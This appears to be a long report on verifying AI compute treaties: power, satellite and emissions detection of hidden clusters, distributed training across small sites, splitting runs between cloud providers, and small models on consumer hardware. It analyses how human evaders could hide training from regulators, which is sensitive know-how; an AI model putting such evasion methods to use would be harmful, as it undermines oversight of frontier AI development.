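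Hidden computing becomes harder to detect by its electricity use as chips grow more efficient. Scher and Thiergart estimate that chips do about 1.6 times as much work per watt each year. At that rate, computing power that draws 10 megawatts today would draw 2.4 megawatts in three years and about 1 megawatt in five. Better algorithms also reduce electricity use. If the FLOP needed for a given capability keeps falling by a factor of three a year, the electricity needed falls by a factor of 4.8 a year. After two years, an evader could match today's 330-megawatt-hour run with about 14 megawatt-hours, the amount one and a half homes use in a year. Neither trend is certain to continue, but if they do, an authority that relies on a fixed megawatt threshold would gradually miss more hidden computing.

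### Who else uses that much power?

A utility can easily see a load of 10 megawatts, but other customers have similar loads. The comparisons below come mainly from Koopmanschap and Barten, who took their counts of data centres from a 2023 survey of the industry by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim.

| Load | H100-equivalents | Data centres worldwide above this load | Other users with a steady load | Usual cooling equipment |
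|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | About 10,000 | 335–1,325 | Cryptocurrency mines, smelters, chip factories, paper mills | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers |
| 1 MW | About 1,000 | Thousands to tens of thousands | Large hospitals, hotels, cold stores | Air-cooled chillers |
| 100 kW | About 100 | 10,000–30,000 | Mid-sized businesses with refrigeration or round-the-clock work | Ordinary air-conditioning units |

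Pilz and Heim were only 70% confident in their range for the largest sites. The range is probably too low, because their data lacked many Chinese sites and many data centres that companies run for themselves. Their survey also came before most of the current building boom. For smaller sites, a steady load of 100 kilowatts is very weak evidence of hidden chips, because the United States alone has millions of mid-sized commercial electricity customers.

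Cryptocurrency mines are especially hard to distinguish from AI data centers because their machines also run day and night. The US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 in the United States, with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts. That averages 75 megawatts per mine, enough for 58,000 to 75,000 H100s. If a mine's owner replaced the mining machines with AI chips that drew the same power, the electricity bill wouldn't change.

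Ordinary data centres could hide AI chips in the same way. A cluster of 5,000 H100s needs about 6 megawatts, and Scher and Thiergart note that hundreds of existing data centres have at least that much capacity. They cite a 2024 estimate that more than 80% of data-centre electricity went to work other than AI. Even a complete list of the world's data centres would consist mostly of buildings with few or no AI chips, and inspectors are unlikely to be allowed into those that hold classified government networks. This is one reason Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for data centres.

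### Why most alarms would be false

When hidden sites are rare, even a good test produces mostly false alarms. Suppose an authority screens 30,000 sites, of which 10 hide AI chips. Its test catches 90% of the hidden sites and wrongly flags 1% of the innocent ones. These numbers are invented, and real screening could do much worse. The authority would flag 9 hidden sites and about 300 innocent ones:

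**9 ÷ (9 + 300) ≈ 3% of flags are right**

The result depends heavily on how many sites the authority has to screen. The next table varies that number but keeps the same 10 hidden sites and error rates.

| Sites screened | Hidden sites flagged | Innocent sites flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,300 | 9 | 13 | 41% |
| 30,000 | 9 | 300 | 3% |
| 1,000,000 | 9 | 10,000 | 0.1% |

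Screening with a 3% success rate is still useful if inspectors can visit every flagged site. A government could manage 309 visits, and the screening would spare it from visiting the other 29,700 sites. Ten thousand visits to find nine clusters would be much harder to justify. In either case, a flag is weak evidence against any particular owner, and a court might reasonably refuse to issue a search warrant based on an electricity bill.

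A second test, such as satellite images, could remove many of the false alarms among the 309 flagged sites. If it had the same error rates as the power records, and the errors in the two tests were unrelated, about 8 hidden sites and 3 innocent ones would remain flagged. The real improvement would be smaller because the two tests seem only partly independent, although Koopmanschap and Barten treat them as fully so. A large hospital, for example, has both a steady load and big chillers, so both tests could easily flag it.

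### What satellites can see

In an aerial photograph, cooling equipment is the main feature that distinguishes a data centre from other buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten calculate that 10,000 H100-equivalents fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres. Removing their 10 megawatts of heat takes a row of tall cooling towers or a large chiller plant, which looks odd beside such a small building. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones.

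Smaller clusters look more ordinary from the outside. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the long, box-shaped chillers found on many hospitals and offices. One with 100 fits in a 12-metre shipping container, and its outdoor cooling units look like those of a small business.

The best-known test of automatic detection fits this pattern. In 2025, Joshua Clymer built a classifier (a program that learns to sort examples into categories) to recognise data centres from above. It found every site in its sample with more than 10 megawatts of capacity and missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. Four sites are far too few to establish a limit, because a program that could recognise half of all small data centres would still miss four in a row about once in sixteen tries. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their 10-megawatt figure depends on this one analysis,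 and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. Disguise would make even large sites harder to find.

Epoch AI's catalogue of frontier data centres shows that satellite images are useful when an investigator already knows where to look. Epoch finds candidate sites through public reports and earlier research, then uses the images to help confirm the details. This works for companies that announce their projects and apply for permits, but the owner of a secret site would try to avoid leaving such records.

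Infrared cameras measure heat directly, and *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) considers them particularly promising for finding concealed data centres. Scher and Thiergart suggest looking for buildings that stay at nearly the same temperature day and night. The main difficulty is resolution. Each thermal reading from the Landsat-8 satellite covers a square 100 metres across, five times the area of the 2,000-square-metre building, so the building's heat blends into its surroundings. A newer commercial satellite, HotSat-2, takes a reading every 3.5 metres, or about 160 readings over the same roof. That should be enough to examine a suspected building, though bakeries and foundries also give off heat all night.

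The International Atomic Energy Agency already uses satellite images to check what governments report about their nuclear activities and to plan inspections. Baker and colleagues recommend a similar approach for AI, with inspectors visiting sites that look suspicious in the images. They also suggest asking suppliers of other specialised data-centre equipment what they have delivered, which could produce leads that satellite images don't.

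### Hiding chips under the sea or underground

An underwater data centre would have no visible cooling equipment, because the sea would carry the heat away. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines whether someone could hide 100,000 H100-equivalents this way. In its scenario, 75 to 100 steel pods on the seabed would draw 150 to 200 megawatts in total.

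A thermal satellite would probably miss it. Sea-surface temperatures vary naturally by 0.3 to 0.5°C even in relatively stable waters, so the operator needs to keep the warming below about 0.3°C. Teague and colleagues calculate how fast the water must flow to do that. They assume a cluster 100 metres wide and heat that mixes through the top 10 metres of water. A cubic metre of seawater absorbs about 4 megajoules for each degree it warms, so the slowest safe current is:

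**200 MW ÷ (4 MJ × 0.3°C × 100 m × 10 m) ≈ 0.17 metres per second**

Coastal currents are usually faster. In a calm lake the surface could warm by 0.7 to 2.4°C, so an evader would avoid sheltered water.

Listening for the site would also be difficult. The transformers would hum at twice the frequency of the electricity supply, but Teague and colleagues estimate that a sensor would have to be within 5 to 20 kilometres to detect it. That range is within the 22 kilometres of sea that a coastal state controls. Ships and wind farms also make a similar hum.

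Building and repairing the pods would be much harder to conceal. Only about 60 ships in the world lay submarine cables, perhaps 20 to 30 of them can lay power cables of the necessary size, and analysts can follow their movements. Training also needs frequent repairs. Meta's Llama 3 run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 chips, or about one every three hours. If interruptions rise in proportion to the number of chips, a cluster of 100,000 would have one about every half hour. Nobody can replace a faulty part in a sealed pod without raising it. The largest such project so far, off Shanghai, was running at 2.3 megawatts in May 2026 and isn't fully submerged.

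Teague and colleagues conclude that the sea is a less likely hiding place than a mine or an ordinary industrial building. Their argument is convincing, but it doesn't help an authority much, because the alternatives are easier to build and maintain. Sensors can pick up the vibration of fans and compressors underground, but only from nearby, so they are better for confirming a suspicion than for searching a country. The operator could also dampen the vibration.

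### When a site makes its own electricity

Utility records can't reveal a site that never buys electricity from the grid. Koopmanschap and Barten consider off-grid power a relatively easy way to avoid power monitoring at any scale. They add that policies encouraging data centres to supply their own power could make private power plants look normal. Scher and Thiergart note that US naval reactors produce tens to low hundreds of megawatts each, so a government that already builds such reactors could also use one to power a large hidden cluster.

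Private power plants can also be detected from their pollution, at least when they are very large and dirty. Gauld, Varon and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space*, studied Colossus 2, a data centre in Memphis with about 770,000 chips that draws nearly a gigawatt. Its owner, SpaceXAI, powers it from gas turbines about 1.5 kilometres away in Mississippi. The turbines emit polluting gases called nitrogen oxides, and NASA's TEMPO satellite measures one of these gases every hour across the United States. The researchers averaged the readings over two-week periods and subtracted the pollution present before the plant opened.

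They first detected the plant in December 2025, when it was emitting about 530 kilograms an hour. After February 2026 its emissions averaged 870 kilograms an hour, roughly 19 times the 47 kilograms they expected from the permit for the plant's permanent turbines. Most of the temporary turbines had no equipment to remove the gases. This method would not have detected the plant if it had emitted only the expected amount.

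Finding a hidden cluster this way would be much harder. Gauld and colleagues put the emissions of turbines without pollution controls at 0.93 grams per kilowatt-hour. At that rate, a 10-megawatt plant powering 10,000 H100-equivalents would emit about 9 kilograms an hour, and a 100-megawatt plant about 93. The random error in a two-week measurement was 213 kilograms an hour, so the satellite would probably miss both. The researchers also knew where to look. An investigator without an address would do better to find out who has bought turbines or ordered a gas pipeline.

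### What authorities already record

Anyone who wants a large new grid connection has to apply to a utility, which checks whether its lines and transformers can carry the load. The utility therefore learns of a 10-megawatt site before any chips run there, but it has no particular reason to ask what the machines are for.

Rules for connecting data centres to the grid are getting stricter because of their sudden power swings. In September 2025, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which oversees grid reliability in the United States and Canada, issued its first formal guidance on the risks of these connections. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) cites a further NERC alert from May 2026, which covers how to model, operate and instrument computing loads. If utilities install faster instruments to protect the grid, those instruments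 could also record the pulses that distinguish training from other steady loads. The readings would go to grid operators, so an AI authority would need legal access to them.

Energy statistics are less complete. In March, EIA (2026) announced three pilot studies of data centres in Texas, Washington state, and the Northern Virginia and Washington, DC, area. It identified 196 companies and planned to ask each about the energy use of at least one site. Participation was voluntary, so the pilots could have covered fewer than 200 data centres. In a letter to senators, EIA described the pilots as a step towards a compulsory national survey and said it would also ask about electricity generated on site. Senator Warren's office (2026) reported that the compulsory survey would follow once the pilots ended, by 30 September. A Senate bill described in the Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers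 and Their Energy Consumption* would authorise EIA and the Environmental Protection Agency to collect annual electricity figures from data centres and cryptocurrency mines.

The European Union's Energy Efficiency Directive of 2023 already requires data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their energy use every year. That is enough power to run roughly 400 to 500 H100s, a far smaller cluster than satellites can reliably detect. The directive exempts data centres used only for defence and civil protection, which leaves out some of the sites a rival government would most want to know about.

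Surveys can help an authority find a hidden cluster even though its owner won't answer honestly. The authority can compare the responses with utilities' lists of large customers, cross off every declared data centre, factory and hospital, and seek an explanation for the large loads that remain. This is like subtracting declared chips from the number made, except that it also finds addresses. It would miss chips hidden inside a declared mine or data centre.

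The comparison also requires accurate records from power companies. A government can demand these records on its own territory, but a rival government hiding a cluster could falsify the records it shares. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* suggests obtaining grid data through espionage or measuring activity on the grid with separate devices. These methods might work against a careless state, but they would not reveal a site with its own power plant.

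### What illegal cryptocurrency mining has shown

Utilities have years of experience finding people who secretly run large numbers of computers. Malaysia's energy ministry reported in 2025 that the national power company had found nearly 14,000 premises stealing electricity for cryptocurrency mining since 2020, at a cost of more than $1 billion. Utilities can therefore find hidden computers in large numbers, but the problem can persist for years after they start looking.

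The comparison is less encouraging for AI because utilities were mainly looking for theft. A power company can measure how much electricity it sends down a local line and compare that with the total on its customers' meters. If the line carries more than the meters record, someone is stealing. An AI developer who pays the bill creates no such gap, and the bill is affordable. At ten US cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity for a run of 10^24 FLOP would cost about $33,000, compared with $500,000 for sixteen H100s.

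Heat has also exposed some miners, sometimes when police suspected something else. In May 2021, police in Sandwell, near Birmingham in England, raided an industrial unit they believed was a cannabis farm. A police drone had detected a lot of heat, and people were visiting at odd hours. Inside, officers found about 100 computers mining Bitcoin on stolen electricity. The heat gave police a good reason to search the unit, but they couldn't tell what was producing it until they went inside.

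### Whose electricity records would an authority have to read?

Screening for hidden clusters means examining the records of many people who own no AI chips. Detailed meter readings can show when a family gets up, goes out and goes to bed. In 2018, a US federal appeals court ruled in a case from Naperville, Illinois, that collecting data on a home's electricity use every fifteen minutes counts as a search under the Constitution. It allowed the city's programme because the purpose was to run the electricity supply rather than to investigate crime. An AI authority looking for violations would find it harder to make that argument. Infrared cameras raise a similar problem, since the Supreme Court ruled in *Kyllo v. United States* (2001) that police generally need a warrant to point one at a home.

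An authority could avoid most of these difficulties by looking only at large customers. A minimum of 100 kilowatts, about 90 times the average load of an American home, would exclude nearly every household. The authority might not need detailed readings, because bills for large customers often list peak demand as well as total use. Dividing the average load by the peak gives a rough measure of how steady the load was.

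A floor of 100 kilowatts would be low enough for a training limit of 10^25 FLOP, because an evader would need about 160 kilowatts to reach that limit in two years. It would be too high for the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, whose 16-chip clusters draw only 16 to 21 kilowatts. To find them, the authority would have to examine the records of small shops, farms and some large houses, where the signal would be weakest and it would have the most innocent customers to rule out.

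## What happens when training is spread over many small sites?

A site with sixteen H100s draws so little power that it would rarely stand out in electricity records. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues allows such sites because one alone would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. Several sites training the same model could reach that total much sooner. Slow connections between sites used to prevent this, but no longer do, at least for models well below the frontier.

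### Why training needed one building

In the usual method, each group of chips holds a full copy of the model and uses a different batch of data to calculate a small change to every parameter. The groups then exchange and average their changes, and all apply the same update. This cycle is called a step, and no group can begin the next one until the exchange is finished.

The list of changes is about as long as the model itself, so the exchange needs very fast links. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, put the speed of links between servers in a data centre at tens of gigabytes per second. An internet connection typically carries hundreds of megabits per second, roughly a thousand times less. For a model with a few billion parameters, one exchange over a home connection would take tens of minutes, while a step in a data centre can take less than a second. Large models also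 don't fit on a single chip, so chips must pass intermediate results to each other within every step.

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) gives an example in which a training step takes 4 seconds and exchanging data over the internet takes 60. The chips then work for 4 seconds out of every 64, or 6.25% of the time.

### Training with far less communication

In 2023, Arthur Douillard and colleagues introduced DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication" training. Each site trains its own copy of the model alone for many steps, then sends only the change in its parameters since the last exchange. The sites combine these changes into a new shared model and resume training from there. If the sites in the example exchange every 500 steps, they train for 2,000 seconds and then communicate for 60, which keeps the chips busy 97% of the time.

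However, the copies of the model drift apart while they train alone. Two copies may find different good solutions whose average is worse than either. More frequent exchanges reduce the drift but need more bandwidth.

Compressing the updates saves more bandwidth. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes training a model with 72 billion parameters at up to 20 sites, which exchanged updates every 30 steps. Each site sent only the 64 largest of every 4,096 changes and rounded each to one of four values, which made each message 146 times smaller. The site kept a record of whatever it left out and added part of that to later updates, so little information was lost for good.

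The full list of changes, at 32 bits each, would be about 290 gigabytes, and a step took 40 seconds. Sending the full list at every step would need a connection of 58 gigabits per second. Exchanging every 30 steps and compressing each message brings the average down to:

**58 gigabits per second ÷ (30 × 146) ≈ 13 megabits per second**

Each site also has to download the other sites' updates. With 20 sites, each needs about 250 megabits per second for this, which a good home connection can provide.

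Lidin and colleagues report that communication took 70 seconds after every 20 minutes of training, on connections limited to 110 megabits per second for uploads and 500 for downloads. These figures are hard to reconcile, because at those speeds a site would need more than two minutes to upload its 2 gigabytes and about ten to download everyone else's. Perhaps the limits applied to each chip rather than each site. But even if communication took twelve minutes each time, the chips would have spent more than 60% of the time training.

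### What distributed runs have achieved

The total FLOP of a training run is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. This makes it possible to compare the main public runs with GPT-5, whose training compute Epoch AI has estimated.

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Hardware | Reported efficiency | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
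| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | Up to 14 sites with 8 H100s each | Computing 82% of the time | 6 × 10^22 |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | Up to 20 sites with at least 8 B200s each | Computing 94.5% of the time | 4.8 × 10^23 |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 330 contributors, mostly with consumer cards | 63% of the efficiency of an H100 cluster | 2.6 × 10^22 |
| GPT-5, for comparison | Not public | Not public | Data centres | Not public | 6.6 × 10^25 |

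INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B used data-centre chips that various contributors linked over the internet. Covenant-72B is the largest such run with enough published detail to check. It used about 1/140 of the training compute estimated for GPT-5, a 2025 model, and half the amount that the draft treaty would ban. 0G Labs (2026) claims to have trained a larger model, with 107 billion parameters, in July 2025. Its press release doesn't give the number of tokens, so the two runs can't be compared by FLOP.

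INTELLECT-1 was smaller than Covenant-72B but may matter more for regulators. Each of its sites had at most half the chips that the draft treaty allows without supervision, yet the run was six times the size at which the treaty requires monitoring. Each Covenant-72B site had the equivalent of at least 18 H100s, just over the treaty's chip limit.

It is less clear how much quality a model loses when developers train it this way. Covenant-72B did about as well as Meta's Llama 2 70B, ahead on some tests and behind on others, after training on roughly half as many tokens. But Llama 2 dates from 2023, and better training data could have offset any loss from distributed training. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fully controlled. Another distributed run, Psyche Consilience, used about 2.9 × 10^23 FLOP to train a 40-billion-parameter model, which scored no better than guessing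 on a standard test of general knowledge.

Large companies also train across several of their own data centres. Kryś and colleagues list GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5 as examples, though the distances between the sites aren't public. These companies want more electricity than one location can supply, and each of their sites is probably large enough to find. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes how a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart could share a run that draws 10 gigawatts, but Epoch AI expects developers to build multi-gigawatt data centres first.

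Training runs on volunteers' own computers are much further behind. The contributors to Pluralis-8B used mostly gaming and workstation cards, and joined or left whenever they liked. Few of these cards can hold a large model on their own, so Avraham and colleagues divided the model into seven parts and gave each contributor one. The run processed about 170,000 tokens per second, roughly as many as 22 H100s would at the efficiency Meta achieved with Llama 3. At the pace the run kept over its 40 days, reaching 10^24 FLOP would take more than four years.

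A larger group of volunteers could supply more computing power. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, had 280,000 graphics cards at its peak and passed 10^18 operations per second. At that speed, a run of 10^24 FLOP would take 12 days. Kryś and colleagues warn that training is a very different kind of work, so the real speed would be much lower. Unreliable connections are one problem. In *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain*, Toth and Oprisa (2026) trained parts of a small model separately and simulated such connections on a single machine. Quality fell sharply when fewer than about 60% of the updates arrived in time.

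Home computers may be more useful after the main training run. To teach a model to reason, developers have it attempt many problems and reward the good answers. The model may make a thousand attempts for each update to its parameters, and each attempt is a short text that is easy to send. Volunteers could therefore produce the attempts while better-equipped sites update the model. The results so far are unimpressive, though. INTELLECT-2, a model trained this way, seems to do worse than the model it started from, possibly for unrelated reasons.

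Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* estimates that the compute used in decentralized training runs has been growing about 20-fold a year. It concludes that frontier-scale training over the internet is technically feasible, but that independent developers are unlikely to gather enough chips for it this decade. Recent growth looks slower. Covenant-72B used eight times as much compute as INTELLECT-1 did about 15 months earlier, which is roughly a fivefold increase per year. Compute for notable models has grown about fourfold a year, so the gap seems to be closing slowly. But two runs are very little evidence, and a company or government that already owned the chips wouldn't have to wait for volunteers.

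### Limits per site and limits per owner

Suppose an evader is willing to wait 180 days. A site with 16 H100-equivalents could do this much work in that time:

**16 chips × 10^15 FLOP per second × 15.6 million seconds ≈ 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP**

If linking the sites caused no losses, four such sites would reach 10^24 FLOP, 40 would reach 10^25 and about 400 would reach 10^26. At Meta's efficiency, the evader would need about 10, 100 and 1,000 sites, respectively.

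A limit on chips per site can't cap the size of a training run, because an evader can spread the run over more sites. Lowering the limit from sixteen chips to eight would double the number of sites the evader has to equip and staff for the same run, but it would also bring many more honest owners under supervision.

A limit on chips per owner works better because someone with four such sites owns 64 chips, wherever they are. But the authority has to know who the real owner is. If a different front company bought the chips for each of 400 sites, an official would have to notice that the same people were behind all of them. Comparing chips made with chips declared wouldn't reveal this, because the 6,400 chips at those sites would be about 0.03% of the world total, too few to show up as a gap. And if the chips belonged to hundreds of genuine volunteers, no single owner would be over the limit.

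The draft treaty forbids this kind of evasion, because it treats chips working on the same job as one group. But it is hard for the authority to find out that the four sites have begun training together.

According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Executive Order 14110 covered clusters above 10^20 operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s, but only if their internal network was faster than 100 gigabits per second. That condition made sense when slowly connected chips couldn't train a large model together. Today it would exempt some of the groups of chips a regulator would most want to know about.

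### Splitting a run between cloud companies

A developer doesn't have to own chips to try to evade oversight. Kryś and colleagues describe "compute structuring", in which a developer divides a training run among several cloud companies so that no part is large enough to report. Each company would see only a customer doing a modest amount of work. The name comes from banking, where criminals split a large deposit into smaller ones that fall below the reporting limit.

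Before DiLoCo, a developer could already split a training run to keep each part below a regulatory limit (structuring), but the parts would have spent most of their time waiting for each other. Low-communication training removes much of that waiting. It also weakens the new US rule on remote access, because a Chinese developer that stayed below the limit at each of several unrelated providers could now train a single model on all the chips it rented.

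Cloud companies know how many chip-hours each customer uses because they bill for them. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim have proposed that the companies add up these hours and issue a warning when a customer approaches a legal limit, without looking at the customer's data or code. This would catch a training run split over time at one company. To catch a run split between companies, the companies would have to share their totals with each other or with an authority, and agree on who the customer is. Kryś and colleagues judged in 2025 that work on identity checks and workload monitoring was progressing too slowly. Software that recognises training from a machine's behaviour is less accurate when a run spans several providers, so it can't replace shared records.

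### How much would an evader lose?

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (May 2026), by Robi Rahman, gives the most detailed estimate. Rahman works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which also produced the draft treaty, so he is testing his colleagues' plan for weaknesses. He built a simulator in which a wealthy developer trains a model across sites that each have no more than 16 H100-equivalents, joined by 100-megabit internet connections.

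The simulator multiplies the raw FLOP by several penalties. Infrequent exchanges waste 2–10% of the work, and compression wastes about 1%. Averaging many copies that have drifted apart causes the largest loss, which can range from 10% to 85%. A further penalty reflects the small memory at each site, because an evader may have to train a model that is too small for the amount of compute and so performs worse than a larger one would.

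Rahman allows the evader 740 days for a training run. In today's market, a run that long would be pointless, because newer chips and methods would overtake it within about four and a half months. He assumes a treaty would slow progress enough to make a two-year run worthwhile. The "no losses" column below shows the result of the earlier arithmetic for the same 740 days.

| Training run (FLOP) | Sites needed with no losses | Sites needed in the simulation | Hardware cost | Single-site training that would give equal quality (FLOP) |
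|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 1 | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 10^25 | 10 | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| 3.8 × 10^25 (Llama 3.1 405B) | 37 | 625 | $441 million | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| 10^26 | 98 | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 |

Rahman concludes that distributed training could exceed every existing or proposed limit on training while each site stays below every proposed limit on cluster size. The table supports that, but not his further claim that the models could be as capable as current frontier models. His most expensive run would produce a model about as good as one trained with 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP at a single site, which is Epoch AI's estimate of the training compute for GPT-4 and about a third of its estimate for GPT-5. He replies that the quality penalty is too harsh because developers often choose a small model so that it is cheaper to run. That is reasonable for a moderate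 mismatch between model size and data, but in this case the evader would use 51 times the ideal amount of data for a model of that size.

The results for the largest runs are also the least certain. Rahman based the penalties on experiments with at most 16 copies of a model and 16 billion parameters, then extrapolated them to as many as 250 times more copies. He also assumes that the evader has enough good data and that every site finishes its work on time, and both assumptions favour the evader. But the methods are improving quickly. The simulator originally assumed that sites could compress their updates by a factor of 16, and Rahman had to raise that to 150 after Covenant-72B.

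Google is also working on these methods. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) presents a version that keeps training when some machines fail and can mix different kinds of chip. Regulators might therefore be unable to stop a training run by closing one site. An evader could also add old, unregistered chips to a smaller number of registered ones.

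Rahman modelled a rule that limited only the speed of the chips at each site. He recommends also limiting their total memory to that of sixteen H100s, as the version of the draft treaty described earlier does. He estimates that adding the memory limit would raise the cost of a 10^25 run by about half and require roughly five times as many sites for a model of the same quality. The limit would affect few other people, since ordinary research workstations have much less memory.

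Connection speed matters even more. If each site had only 10 megabits per second, the cost of a 10^25 FLOP training run would rise from $31 million to $2.8 billion. No government could slow everyone's internet connection to that level, but inspectors could limit the links in a supervised facility. Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and very slow ones outside. Better compression makes it harder to choose a speed that prevents training but still lets the chips run finished models.

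### Is AI training just ordinary distributed computing?

A sceptic might conclude that the whole approach is out of date. Banks, scientists and film studios also spread work over many computers, often with the same chips and the same kinds of network. If training no longer needs a special building, a government could hardly police it without policing distributed computing in general. Advocates of distributed AI welcome this prospect, as the title of Brukhman's *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026) suggests. Kryś and colleagues take no side on whether it would be good, but they warn that a network of computers that coordinate directly would have no obvious off-switch.

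Monitoring network traffic is unlikely to reveal training spread over many sites, because most traffic is encrypted and the compressed updates that sites exchange are small enough to look unremarkable. Rahman rates the effectiveness of traffic monitoring as very low against both companies and states.

But a regulator could look for the chips instead of trying to recognise training from its traffic. Spreading training over many sites increases the number of chips an evader needs, because it makes training less efficient. The 10^26 run in Rahman's table would take about 75,000 H100s, which somebody would have to buy, finance and deliver. A registry that was wrong by 1% could still miss them in its totals, since they are only about 0.4% of the world's stock. Investigators would have a better chance of finding them by tracing the $3.8 billion in payments, much as banks look for large sums split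 into small deposits.

The evader would also need many more people, and any of them could become a whistleblower. One team can run a single data centre, but thousands of sites need electricians, technicians and landlords across a wide area. Rahman expects whistleblower programmes to work well against companies and poorly against governments, which can punish informants and keep them out of reach. Inspectors who found one site might also learn where the others were. If the training run could survive the loss of any one site, they would do best to visit several at once.

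Existing volunteer runs also have people in charge. A company-run gatekeeper admits every computer that joins Pluralis-8B's network. In the Covenant-72B run, participants exchanged updates through storage rented from Cloudflare, an American internet company, and a validator chose which updates to accept. A court order to any of these organisations could have disrupted the training. Kryś and colleagues found in 2025 that nobody had yet built a training network without such central points, though several start-ups were trying.

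Finally, losses grow with the size of the training run. The simulated evader needs twice as many sites as it would without losses for a run of 10^24 FLOP, but 48 times as many for 10^26 FLOP. Basic limits on moving data cause some of this increase. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimates that, with present technology, even the best data centres could not efficiently complete a run above 2 × 10^28 FLOP in three months.

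These replies are strong for a run of 10^26 FLOP but weak for one of 10^24 FLOP, which would need only two sites and $1.6 million of hardware. That hardware would not stand out in purchase records, a handful of trusted people could run the sites, and the losses would be only about 20%. Distributed training therefore undermines the draft treaty's low limit the most.

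## What can tracking do about models that run on consumer hardware?

Even an evader who spreads a training run over many sites needs a lot of chips. Someone who only wants to use a finished model may need just one, and it doesn't have to be an AI chip. The smaller open-weight models run on consumer hardware, such as gaming cards, laptops and desktop computers. Tracking AI chips reveals nothing about this use. How much that matters depends on what the small models can do and how fast they are improving.

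### What one gaming card can do

A gaming card is useless for training a frontier model. Suppose it does 10^14 useful FLOP per second, a tenth of the figure used so far for an H100. A run at the draft treaty's limit would take:

**10^24 FLOP ÷ 10^14 FLOP per second = 10^10 seconds ≈ 317 years**

Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further on new data to change its behaviour or teach it a subject, takes much less computation. Ten million tokens, roughly a hundred books, would be a generous amount of data for a hobbyist. Training a model with 27 billion parameters on that much data takes about 6 × 27 billion × 10 million, or 1.6 × 10^18 FLOP, which the same card could do in about four and a half hours. Memory is the tighter limit, because ordinary training stores several extra numbers for every parameter. Hobbyists reduce the memory needed by compressing the original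 parameters, keeping them fixed, and training a small set of added ones.

Running a model takes the least work of all, and what matters is whether the parameters fit in the card's memory. Developers usually publish each parameter as a 16-bit number. Users can round these to 4 bits, with some loss of quality, so a model with 30 billion parameters takes up:

**30 billion × 4 bits ÷ 8 bits per byte = 15 GB**

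That only just fits on a gaming card with 24 GB. Epoch AI allows slightly more than 4 bits per parameter, about 7 GB for the model's record of a conversation of 8,000 tokens, and 2 GB for other software. On those assumptions, a 24 GB card can hold a model of up to about 27 billion parameters, and a 32 GB card about 40 billion. To run a 30-billion-parameter model on the smaller card, the user would have to keep conversations shorter or compress the record. Models that reason at length need more memory. If a model writes 20,000 tokens per answer, the record grows to about 16 GB. Unless the user compresses it, that leaves room for only 11 billion parameters on the smaller card and 25 billion on the larger one.

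| Activity | Work (FLOP) | Time on one gaming card |
|---|---|---|
| Training a model the size of GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 21,000 years |
| Training at the draft treaty's limit | 10^24 | 317 years |
| Fine-tuning a 27-billion-parameter model on 10 million tokens | 1.6 × 10^18 | 4.5 hours |
| Writing a 1,000-word answer with that model | 7 × 10^13 | Under a minute |

Scher and Thiergart warn that what regulators should target depends on where the danger comes from. If a published model is generally capable and lacks only some dangerous skill, the risk may come from fine-tuning. If the model is already dangerous, regulators may have to monitor everyone who can run it.

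### How good are the models that fit?

Models that run on consumer hardware are good, and they improved a lot during 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Small Open Source AI Models (4B-40B)* ranks them on an index that estimates general ability from many tests. The table gives their scores from November 2026 and their sizes, which are calculated using Epoch AI's allowance per parameter.

| Model | Developer | Parameters | Size at about 4 bits | Index score |
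|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nanbeige4.3-33B | Nanbeige | 33 billion | 18 GB | 306 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | Alibaba | 27 billion | 15 GB | 303 |
| Muse Glimmer | Meta | 30 billion | 16 GB | 267 |
| K2 Horizon 7B | Institute of Foundation Models | 7 billion | 4 GB | 263 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Google | 31 billion | 17 GB | 254 |

K2 Horizon 7B scores higher than Gemma 4, a model more than four times its size, and its parameters would fit in the memory of an ordinary laptop.

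Qwen, the Alibaba team behind Qwen3.8-27B, tested it against Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's leading model in February 2026. Qwen3.8-27B scored lower on Terminal-Bench 2.1, in which a model carries out tasks by typing commands into a computer (73.0 against 78.2), and on a test of writing a whole program from a description (42.3 against 47.6). It scored higher on SWE-bench Pro, which tests the repair of real software (61.7 against 53.4). Alibaba released the model some time between August and November, so on these tests a model that runs on one gaming card was roughly six to nine months behind a leading one.

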